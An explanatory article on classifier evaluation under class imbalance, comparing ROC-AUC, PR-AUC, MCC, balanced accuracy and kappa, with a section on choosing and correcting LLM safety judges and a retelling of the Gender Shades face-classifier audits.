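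Saito and Rehmsmeier found a similar reversal in real data when they retested five programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which code for small regulatory molecules. One test set, from the worm *C. elegans*, had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.886, but a PR-AUC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a ROC-AUC of 0.772 and the highest PR-AUC, 0.106. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every program except MiRFinder as close to random in precision. That is a little harsh, since random ranking would have a PR-AUC of about 0.008 on this set and RNAmicro had more than six times that. Still, a biologist who can check only a few candidates should prefer MiRFinder, which had a precision of about 25% at 25% recall.

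### The advice in recent papers

Researchers still follow this advice. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) warns that the ROC curve can mislead on imbalanced classes and suggests the precision-recall curve. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) picks the final version of its classifier by the highest PR-AUC because many abnormalities are rare.

Wu, Han and Yuan (2026), in *VAE-Inf*, cite Saito and Rehmsmeier and treat PR-AUC as a primary measure for their own detector of rare cases. One of their tests used card payments of which 0.17% were fraudulent. These are the results for their detector and three others:

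| Detector | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Frauds missed at an FPR of about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.961 | 0.453 | 19.4% |
| DeepSAD | 0.955 | 0.841 | 11.2% |
| PReNet | 0.980 | 0.705 | 10.2% |
| VAE-Inf | 0.975 | 0.856 | 10.2% |

DevNet has a slightly higher ROC-AUC than DeepSAD but little more than half its PR-AUC. PReNet has a higher ROC-AUC than VAE-Inf and a lower PR-AUC, yet both miss the same share of frauds at an FPR of 1%. The test set had more than 56,000 legitimate payments and about 100 frauds, so at that FPR each model raises over 560 false alarms and catches about 90 frauds. Precision is already low there, so nearly all of the difference in their PR-AUC must come from stricter thresholds. That difference matters to a bank that can investigate only 100 payments, but not to one that can investigate 650.

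### Which ranking mistakes each area rewards

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that this is the real difference between the two areas. They think users should choose based on which errors they most want to remove, and that imbalance is the wrong reason to prefer PR-AUC. The paper, presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rests on three theorems.

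Theorem 1 puts the two areas in the same form:

ROC-AUC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × E[FPR(*t*) / P(score > *t*)]

E stands for an average over the positives, with the threshold *t* set at each positive's score in turn. ROC-AUC is 1 minus the average share of negatives that score above each positive. For PR-AUC, each share is divided by P(score > *t*), the share of all cases that score above the threshold, before averaging. The average is then multiplied by the share of negatives in the data and subtracted from 1. Near the top of the ranking, very few cases score above the threshold, so the divisor is small and a false positive there lowers PR-AUC a great deal.

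Theorem 2 concerns a single mistake, which McDermott and colleagues define as a negative ranked directly above a positive. Swapping the two corrects it. The theorem says that every such correction raises ROC-AUC by the same amount, while PR-AUC rises more when the mistake is higher in the list. A ranking of six cases has two mistakes to correct:

| Ranking, highest score first | ROC-AUC | Average precision |
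|---|---|---|
| − + + − + − | 0.556 | 0.589 |
| + − + − + − (upper mistake corrected) | 0.667 | 0.756 |
| − + + + − − (lower mistake corrected) | 0.667 | 0.639 |

Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The original ranking orders five of them correctly, and either swap raises that to six. The original ranking's average precision is the mean of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5. The upper swap changes 1/2 to 1, while the lower swap only changes 3/5 to 3/4.

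McDermott and colleagues state Theorem 2 for every ranking, but it needs a condition. A swap raises average precision by the moved positive's new precision divided by the product of its old rank and the number of positives. This gain is normally smaller further down the list, but it can be larger if precision rises fast enough. In the ranking − − − − + + − +, average precision is 0.303. Correcting the upper mistake raises it to 0.319, and correcting the lower one raises it to 0.321. The lower correction gains more because the list starts with four negatives. In a well-calibrated model, precision is normally highest at the top, so the theorem should usually hold.

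### Groups with different prevalence

Theorem 3 applies this to a population with two groups, one with far fewer positives. If the model is perfectly calibrated for that group, nearly all its members get low scores, so mistakes among them are near the bottom of the ranking. As the group's prevalence approaches zero, the probability that the correction that most raises PR-AUC involves two members of the other group approaches 1. A developer who tunes a model by PR-AUC may therefore improve it mainly for the group with more positives.

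McDermott and colleagues tested this on simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, starting from an overall ROC-AUC of about 0.85. In one procedure, they used 200 cases per group and made 50 corrections, each time choosing the one that most raised the chosen measure. In the other, they used 100 cases per group and took 25 steps, at each one trying 15 small random reshufflings of the ranking and keeping the best. They ran both procedures on 20 random datasets.

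Optimizing ROC-AUC improved the two groups about equally. Optimizing PR-AUC improved the 5% group much more, and in the reshuffling procedure the ROC-AUC of the 1% group fell. But 100 cases at a prevalence of 1% include only about one positive, so a group's result could depend on where a single case ended up. The experiment shows that the effect can happen but gives little idea of how large it is in practice.

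The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four standard datasets about incomes, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race in each. They tested whether models with a high overall PR-AUC favored the higher-prevalence group more than models with a high overall ROC-AUC did. The results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence. Where prevalence differed more, the models with a high PR-AUC did favor the higher-prevalence group more. The size of this effect rose with the difference in prevalence across the eight comparisons (rank correlation 0.905). However, eight comparisons from four datasets are few, and none had a prevalence ratio near the simulation's 5 to 1.

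### How the claim spread

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, for the claim that PR-AUC is better than ROC-AUC on imbalanced data. They found 424 papers that made the claim. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

The most frequent wrong citation was to Davis and Goadrich, with 144 cases. They recommend the precision-recall *curve* for highly skewed data, but never say that the *area* under it is the better measure. The distinction matters because a reader of the curve can look up the precision at the recall they need, whereas the area averages precision over every level of recall.

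### Choosing a model and reporting its performance

McDermott and colleagues prove theorems about choosing between models, where only the models' ranking matters, even if one measure gives higher values than the other. They recommend ROC-AUC when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, when misses have very serious consequences, and when several groups must share a scarce benefit fairly. They recommend PR-AUC when false positives have very serious consequences and fairness between groups is not a concern, for example when chemists choose a few molecules for expensive tests.

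Their advice about costly misses is only partly convincing. They say themselves that the mistakes that matter most in that case are those at low scores, where a hospital with a low threshold would miss sick patients. ROC-AUC weights all mistakes equally, which makes it better than PR-AUC for this purpose, but a measure restricted to high recall would be better still.

The original complaint was also that a system can have a high ROC-AUC and still give mostly false alarms, which is true. At one health system, the sepsis alert had a ROC-AUC of 0.92, but only a fifth of its alerts were correct.

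This does not make ROC-AUC wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to measures for medical AI, states that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since the area was never meant to express precision or the costs of errors. PR-AUC gives lower values when positives are rare because it measures something different. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, likewise call the usual advice a misinterpretation of how the two curves differ.

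PR-AUC would not tell the nurse or the bank investigator what they need either. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with a prevalence of 1%, average precision is 0.354. That is far above the baseline of 0.01, so the ranking is informative, but it doesn't show how many alerts at a chosen threshold would be false. A model with a lower PR-AUC can also have higher precision at the threshold people use. *iGRAIL* (2026) calls PR-AUC "especially useful" for imbalanced health data, then reports that its own system had a lower PR-AUC than two rivals on two diabetes datasets but better precision at the chosen threshold.

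*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a contest to detect early cancerous changes in the esophagus, cites McDermott and colleagues and takes the sensible position that neither area is always preferable. It also notes that neither shows how many false alarms doctors would face. The complaint about ROC-AUC still justifies expecting anyone who presents a high value for a rare condition to also give precision and recall at the intended threshold, and the prevalence at which they apply.

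### Thresholds nobody would use

ROC-AUC and PR-AUC both include thresholds that no user would choose. ROC-AUC gives the same weight to an FPR between 80% and 90% as to one between 0% and 10%, though few hospitals would accept an alert for 80% of healthy patients. PR-AUC gives equal weight to every level of recall, including levels too low to be useful.

This is harmless when one curve is above the other throughout, but real curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites an earlier comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best everywhere. Hand adds that crossing is especially likely when developers improve a model in small steps, because each version's curve is close to the previous one.

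The Early and Late classifiers have equal areas under the ROC curve but can differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one case in 1,000 is positive and a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms. Total harm is lowest at the threshold where the slope of the ROC curve equals the harm from flagging all the negatives divided by the harm from missing all the positives, here 999 / 100, or about 10. The slope of Late's curve is never above 4, so using Late to flag anyone does more harm than flagging no one. Early does best at 29% recall and an FPR of 0.7%, where total harm is 22% lower than if no one were flagged.

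If a miss did as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, the required slope would be about 0.1 and the result would reverse. The slope of Early's curve never falls below 1/4, so its user would do best to flag everyone, whereas Late's user could clear 29% of the negatives while missing only 0.7% of the positives.

This calculation also partly supports the common advice. If the harms of each kind of error stay the same, rarer positives call for a steeper slope, which means a stricter threshold, and mistakes near the top of the list then matter more. McDermott and colleagues are right that imbalance alone cannot settle the choice of measure, but it does affect which thresholds are sensible. However, rare conditions are often serious, and the greater harm of missing them calls for a more lenient threshold.

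One remedy is to measure the area under only the part of the ROC curve that people might use. Hand traces this partial area back to work by McClish in 1989. Between FPRs of 0% and 10%, the average recall is 45% for Early and 18% for Late, so the partial area separates the two classifiers even though their full areas are the same. The evaluator has to choose the range in advance, since a range chosen after seeing the curves can favor either classifier. Narrowing the range to a single point gives recall at a fixed FPR, which is close to how testers report face verification.

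### Hand's critique and the reply

Hand's main objection to ROC-AUC is that it applies different assumptions about harm to different classifiers. A user who knows how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm can choose the threshold with the least total harm. A user who doesn't know this ratio can decide how likely each possible ratio is, find the least harm for each, and take the average weighted by those likelihoods. Hand proved that ROC-AUC amounts to an average of this kind, but one in which the likelihood of each ratio depends on the classifier's own scores. He calls this "fundamentally incoherent", because how bad a missed fraud is depends on the bank and its customers, not on the software.

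Early and Late both have an area of 0.8, but the two areas are averages over different ratios of harm. When the classes are of equal size, each slope on an ROC curve corresponds to one ratio of the harm of a false alarm to the harm of a miss. Late's slopes run from 4 down to 0, so its area covers only cases in which a false alarm is at most four times as bad as a miss. Early's slopes are all 1/4 or more, so its area covers only cases in which a miss is at most four times as bad as a false alarm.

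Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same distribution of harm ratios for every classifier. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) say it has become widely adopted, and they answer users' questions about how to choose that distribution.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied in part that Hand's objection does not apply to the ordinary meaning of ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. That probability does not depend on the harm assigned to each kind of error, and it has the same meaning for every classifier.

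Their other point is that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. Flach and colleagues drop that assumption. They pick a case at random, use its score as the threshold, and separately pick a ratio of harms, with every ratio equally likely once class sizes are taken into account. The expected loss is then

(1 − ROC-AUC) / 2 + 1/4

The assumptions are the same for every classifier, so a higher ROC-AUC always means a lower expected loss.

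This answers the charge of incoherence, but it assumes an odd user who sets the threshold without regard to harm. For that user, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, all of it from badly chosen thresholds. Flach and colleagues reasonably object that real users don't choose perfectly either, since the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. Most users are probably somewhere between the two assumptions. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later connected several common measures to different ways of choosing a threshold, and advised evaluators to start from what they know about how people will use the model.

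ROC-AUC is therefore a sound measure of ranking but a weak measure of how much harm a system will prevent. An evaluator who knows roughly how bad each error is should calculate the harm directly.

### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some researchers would avoid both areas and use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which describes a classifier at one threshold. It is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the predicted ones, with positives counted as 1 and negatives as 0:

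MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP, FP, TN and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. MCC is 1 when every prediction is right and −1 when every prediction is wrong. *Window Size Versus Accuracy Experiments in Voice Activity Detectors* (2026), which tests programs that detect speech in recordings, gives the usual argument for MCC, which is that it takes all four cells of the confusion matrix into account and that random guessing scores about 0 whatever the class mix.

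Finley's tornado forecasts show the advantage. Their MCC is 0.38. Another 72 false alarms would lower it to 0.28, a drop of about a quarter, but would lower Peirce's score by only a twentieth. MCC falls more because it also depends on precision minus the share of "no tornado" forecasts that turned out wrong. Its size is the geometric mean of that difference and Peirce's score, so it can't be high if precision is poor.

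*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) objects that MCC is too conservative. In one of its examples, a classifier gets two of ten cases wrong and has an MCC of only 0.61. This objection is weak because the classifier missed two of the four positives, and a measure for imbalanced data should reflect that.

A more serious limitation is that MCC requires a threshold. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, note that this requirement can make MCC unstable under extreme imbalance. Two models may also differ in MCC only because their developers chose different thresholds, a problem ROC-AUC avoids.

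MCC also depends on prevalence, although its value for random guessing does not. A test with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 has an MCC of 0.76 when half the cases are positive, 0.32 when 1% are, and 0.11 when 0.1% are. MCC can therefore compare two alerts on the same patients, but it would rank hospitals partly by the share of their patients who are ill.

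## Choosing an automated judge for safety tests

Companies that build large language models test them for safety by sending them thousands of risky prompts and measuring how many answers break the rules, for example by explaining how to make a weapon. Reading every answer by hand is slow and expensive, so a second language model, called the judge, labels each answer as a violation or not. The judge is a classifier, and developers usually pick it by running several candidates on a golden set of answers that people have already labeled.

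Violations are often rare in the golden set, so a judge can miss most of them and still have high accuracy. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that recognized more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Their overall accuracy looked good because few outputs were incorrect.

### The gap between two models

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper from Meta, that developers should choose judges by balanced accuracy. They start from the judge's purpose, which is to show which of several models breaks the rules most often.

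Suppose a share *x* of a model's answers are violations. The judge flags a fraction TPR of those and a fraction FPR of the harmless ones:

reported rate = TPR × *x* + FPR × (1 − *x*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *x*

If the same judge labels a second model's answers, the first term is the same for both models and drops out of the difference:

reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

The multiplier is Peirce's score, and balanced accuracy is the same quantity rescaled, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the largest share of the true gap.

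Take two judges and two models, one of which violates the rules in 2% of its answers and the other in 4%.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy at 2% violations | 98.1% | 94.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Reported rate, first model | 1.09% | 6.70% |
| Reported rate, second model | 1.68% | 8.40% |
| Reported gap | 0.59 points | 1.70 points |

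Judge A has the higher accuracy, but it misses 70% of violations and is barely more accurate than a judge that never flags anything, which scores 98%. Judge B, however, reports a gap nearly three times as large as A's.

Collot and colleagues tested the idea in 100,000 simulated contests, each with three judges and five models. They scored each judge by the share of model pairs it put in the right order. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1 (macro-F1 and F1 are explained below). The chosen judge's score fell short of the best judge's by an average of 3.3 percentage points with balanced accuracy and 6.7 with accuracy. The shortfall with accuracy more than doubled when violations in the golden set went from common to very rare.

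### False alarms add noise

A larger reported gap is easier to detect only if the noise doesn't grow with it. When a judge flags a share *p* of *n* answers, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which rises with *p* for *p* below one half. B flags far more answers than A, and most of the answers it flags are harmless. The number of these false alarms varies from sample to sample, which adds noise to B's share.

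With 2,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the gap is 0.37 points for A and 0.84 for B, so A's gap is 1.6 standard errors and B's is 2.0. B is still the better judge, but its gap is 1.3 times A's when measured in standard errors, compared with 2.9 times when measured in points.

A third judge, C, has the same low FPR as A and a recall of 0.60. The last column shows how many answers per model each judge must label before the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The MCC, the correlation between true and predicted labels, assumes a violation rate of 3%, halfway between the two models' rates.

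| Judge | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | MCC | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.005 | 64.8% | 0.43 | 3,010 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 92.5% | 0.55 | 1,850 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.005 | 79.8% | 0.68 | 1,210 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 560 |

B has much higher balanced accuracy than C, but telling the models apart takes a third fewer answers with C. At an FPR of 0.005, a recall of 0.43 would be enough to tell them apart with the same number of answers as B.

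MCC ranks the judges correctly here, and there is a mathematical reason. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show that

MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(*x*(1 − *x*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)))

The term *p*(1 − *p*) also determines the sampling noise. If all the judges label the same answers, *x* is fixed, so the judge with the highest MCC best detects a small difference between models whose violation rates are near *x*. The number of answers a judge needs to detect that difference is proportional to 1/MCC².

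This weakens two real cases that Collot and colleagues offer as evidence. In the first, 83 of 1,000 answers were violations. One judge caught 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and a more cautious judge caught 47 with 69 false alarms. The first judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%, and Collot and colleagues call it the correct choice. But the two judges' MCCs are nearly equal, at 0.427 and 0.423. In the second case, 200 of 1,000 answers were violations. One judge caught 50 with 20 false alarms, and the other caught 40 with none. The first had slightly higher balanced accuracy, 61% to 60%, but its MCC was lower, 0.35 to 0.41. The first judge would therefore need about a third more answers than the second to detect a small difference between models with violation rates near 20%.

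The simulation did include sampling noise, but it drew each judge's TPR and FPR at random from the full range of 0 to 1. Half of those judges do worse than guessing, and the average one flags half of the harmless answers. Developers more often choose between competent judges with low FPRs, where small differences in FPR matter a great deal. Collot and colleagues also left MCC out of the comparison.

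Balanced accuracy still has one advantage over MCC because it is calculated from TPR and FPR, which can carry over from a golden set with 20% violations to models that violate the rules 2% of the time. An MCC from that golden set does not apply to those models. Chicco and colleagues themselves prefer Peirce's score for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets. A developer who roughly knows the models' violation rates can do better than either single number by using each judge's TPR and FPR from the golden set to calculate how many answers that judge would need.

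### Correcting the reported rate

B reports a violation rate of 6.7% for a model whose true rate is 2%. That is harmless in a ranking but serious in a safety report. Solving the first formula for *x* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For B, the corrected rate is (6.7% − 5%) / 0.85, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges. It shows that an uncorrected judge overstates the rate when the true rate is below FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates it above that point. B therefore overstates any true rate below 33%, and A understates any above 0.7%.

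The correction divides the gap between two models and the noise in that gap by the same number, so it doesn't make the models easier to tell apart. It also adds uncertainty, because the TPR and FPR are estimates. Suppose B labels 2,000 answers from the 2% model, and B's TPR and FPR come from a golden set of 20 violations and 980 harmless answers. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.05 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 4%. More than half the variance comes from uncertainty about the FPR.

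If people instead labeled a random 1,000 of that model's own answers without the judge, the standard error would be only 0.44 points. In this example, the judge saves work only if developers can reuse the golden set for many models or combine the judge's labels with the human ones.

A judge with low recall can make the true defect rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for customer-transaction software that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on its false positive rate. The paper treats these figures as a rough illustration because recall was measured over kinds of defect, while correcting the flagged rate requires recall per case. In one of the paper's tests, the judge flagged nothing, which is very little evidence about the true rate.

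*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, has the opposite problem, a judge that flags too much. It reports uncorrected rates as its main result and gives the corrected ones as a check.

### When errors differ between models

The FPR cancels out of the gap only if it is the same for both models. Suppose B wrongly flags 5% of the first model's harmless answers but only 3% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in a more cautious tone. The reported rates are then 6.7% and 6.5%, so the second model looks slightly safer even though it has twice as many violations. When violations are rare, most answers are harmless, so a small difference in FPR can outweigh a real difference in behavior. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes stable error rates and that judges may favor answers from related models.

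Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case among judges that graded answers to biology questions as correct or incorrect. One judge had a Peirce score of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points lower. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of error rates widened that false deficit to 33 points.

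Prediction-powered inference did best. It starts from human labels of some of each model's answers and refines the estimate using the judge's labels on the rest. It put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates separately for each model, and to weaken their claims when those rates are high or differ widely between models.

According to Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, adding a judge with this method is like multiplying the number of human labels by up to 1 / (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the judge's correlation with the human labels. For yes-or-no labels, *ρ* is the MCC. At a violation rate of 2%, *ρ*² is 0.23 for B and 0.42 for C, so B is worth up to 29% more human labels and C up to 72% more. Arawjo suggests aiming for a *ρ*² of at least 0.4 and discarding judges below 0.2.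 B is only just above the lower limit, even though its balanced accuracy is 92.5%.

### F1 and Cohen's kappa

Collot and colleagues want a measure that does not depend on prevalence, does not change when the two labels swap roles, and counts performance on both classes. Precision fails the first two tests. So does F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier with 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms has an F1 of 0.90, whether it classified 10,000 negatives correctly or none. In another, calling the common class "positive" raises F1 from 0.73 to 0.98 without changing any predictions. Macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, does not depend on which class is called positive, but it still depends on prevalence.

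Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each flagged the same share of answers but chose them at random. When nearly every answer is harmless, chance agreement is close to 1, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Baygin and colleagues hold recall at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90 and lower prevalence from one half to one in a thousand. Kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.014 and F1 from 0.84 to 0.016, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.85.

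Kappa's defenders reply that it should depend on prevalence. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) cites the view of Kraemer and colleagues that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when nearly all the subjects are alike. That seems right for rare violations, since almost every flag from such a judge would be false at a prevalence of one in a thousand. Kappa and F1 also rank the three judges above in the right order. At 3% violations, kappa is 0.40 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.67 for C, and F1 is 0.41, 0.51 and 0.68. Dependence on prevalence is useful when the golden set has the same share of violations as the models under test, and a fault when it doesn't.

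*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection* (Opitz, 2024) adds that kappa, like MCC, gives every random classifier a score of zero, however many classes there are. But an extra error can sometimes raise kappa or MCC, and it never raises balanced accuracy. If the classes are reweighted to equal size, kappa ranks classifiers exactly as balanced accuracy does. Opitz concludes that no measure is perfect and recommends reporting more than one.

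Researchers who validate judges disagree about which metric to use. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa instead of F1 because it "handles class imbalance in a robust manner", but Baygin and colleagues' figures contradict this. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because it drops sharply on skewed data, and reports raw agreement and two adjusted versions, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. These have the same problem as accuracy on imbalanced data. PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus 1, so it ranks judges exactly as accuracy does. If 2% of responses were violations, a judge that never flagged anything would have a PABAK of 0.96 and an AC1 of 0.98.

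### What a golden set can establish

A judge's raw labels can mislead even when its kappa is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two groups with no real difference, using biased judges. In one case with a kappa of 0.81, standard tests on the judge's labels found a significant difference about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Published judges often have no higher kappa than that; in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, the median across ten studies was 0.78.

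A small golden set also provides little information about recall. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) checked its judge on 100 answers and found a kappa of 0.90 to 0.92 with two human annotators. It sensibly sampled answers with both labels, since a random sample of 100 answers with a 2% violation rate would include only about two violations.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth about two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

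The human labels can be uncertain too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), three human raters agreed with a kappa of 0.64 on 50 medical answers. The stricter of the two independent clinicians judged 52% of the answers appropriate, and all four language-model judges gave rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher. A golden set labeled by a more lenient clinician would give the same judges different TPRs and FPRs, and could change which judge a developer chooses.

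## Two audits by group: gender classifiers and a toxic-comment filter

A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's can rank the two models wrongly. Classifiers that deal with people can likewise have error rates that differ by sex, skin color or religion. As with classes, overall accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the test set, so failures in a small group barely change the total. Balancing the classes doesn't fix this, because a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives can still include very few people from some group.

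### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They first found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government face benchmark, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for age and gender classification. They then built a more even test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with a high share of women in parliament.

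Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin type on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The two researchers and a third annotator labeled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Skin type is easy to misjudge from a photograph, and grouping the types reduces the effect of labels that are off by one. The annotators judged gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the programs did.

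The programs came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru tested them in April and May 2017 and found these error rates (the group sizes follow from percentages in the paper):

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
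| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The gender classifiers' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but IBM's misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women and only one of the 385 lighter-skinned men.

Balanced accuracy would not have exposed the problem. IBM's recall was 79.7% for women and 94.4% for men, so its balanced accuracy was 87.1%, close to its plain accuracy of 87.9%. Splitting the results by skin type or gender alone helps more but still understates the failure. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% on darker-skinned people and 21.3% on women, yet darker-skinned men were its best group. Only splitting the results by both attributes shows that it misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women.

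Buolamwini and Gebru use "PPV" for the share of each group that a program classified correctly, which is recall. Their "TPR" works out as precision, so the 96.5% for Microsoft's program is the share of faces labeled female that belonged to women. For Face++, the four group errors give an overall error of 9.2%, not the reported 10.0%. An error near 10% for lighter-skinned women, rather than 6.0%, would fit the paper's totals better.

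A more serious worry is that photo quality might account for the gap, because nearly all the darker-skinned people were African members of parliament, and the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the 437 South African portraits, which were of consistent quality and included both skin groups. The error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to before, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM, so photo quality is unlikely to explain the gap. Skin color may not be the whole cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

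### The same errors on a lighter-skinned test set

Suppose IBM had tested its program on people in the same proportions as IJB-A, where only 4.4% are darker-skinned women and 59.4% are lighter-skinned men. With the error rates above, the overall error would have been

0.044 × 34.7% + 0.160 × 12.0% + 0.202 × 7.1% + 0.594 × 0.3% = 5.1%

IBM could then have reported an accuracy of 94.9% for the same program. The same calculation works for Microsoft and for the mix of people in Adience:

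| Test set's mix | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | IBM accuracy | Microsoft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliaments | 21.3% | 30.3% | 87.9% | 93.7% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 41.6% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 97.8% |

Even if IBM's program had misclassified every darker-skinned woman, its accuracy on the IJB-A mix would have been 92.1%, higher than its actual accuracy on the parliamentary portraits. These figures show only the effect of the mix. Real accuracy on IJB-A or Adience would probably be lower, because their photographs vary more in pose and lighting than official portraits.

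An average that weights the four groups equally also hides the differences between them. For IBM it is 86.5%, even though the program misclassifies a third of one group and almost no one in another, so a report has to give the four rates separately.

### The companies' replies and the second test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their findings to the companies in December 2017. IBM released a new version about two months later, and Microsoft and Face++ followed after about six months. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, and that errors had fallen by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and nine times for women. According to Axios' *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018), IBM also planned to give researchers 36,000 face images spread equally across ethnicities, genders and ages.

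In August 2018 auditors ran the new versions on the same 1,270 portraits and added products from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face-recognition company:

| Company | Overall error | Error on darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | 6.6% | 22.5% |
| Amazon | 8.7% | 31.4% |

All five had an error rate below 1% on lighter-skinned men. The three companies in the first audit had improved most on the group with the most errors, which suggests that publishing error rates by group led to the improvement. But IBM's program, now 95.6% accurate overall, still misclassified one in six darker-skinned women. The companies may also have tuned their programs to portraits of this kind. The auditors had not shared the test set, but the first paper described it in enough detail for someone to rebuild it.

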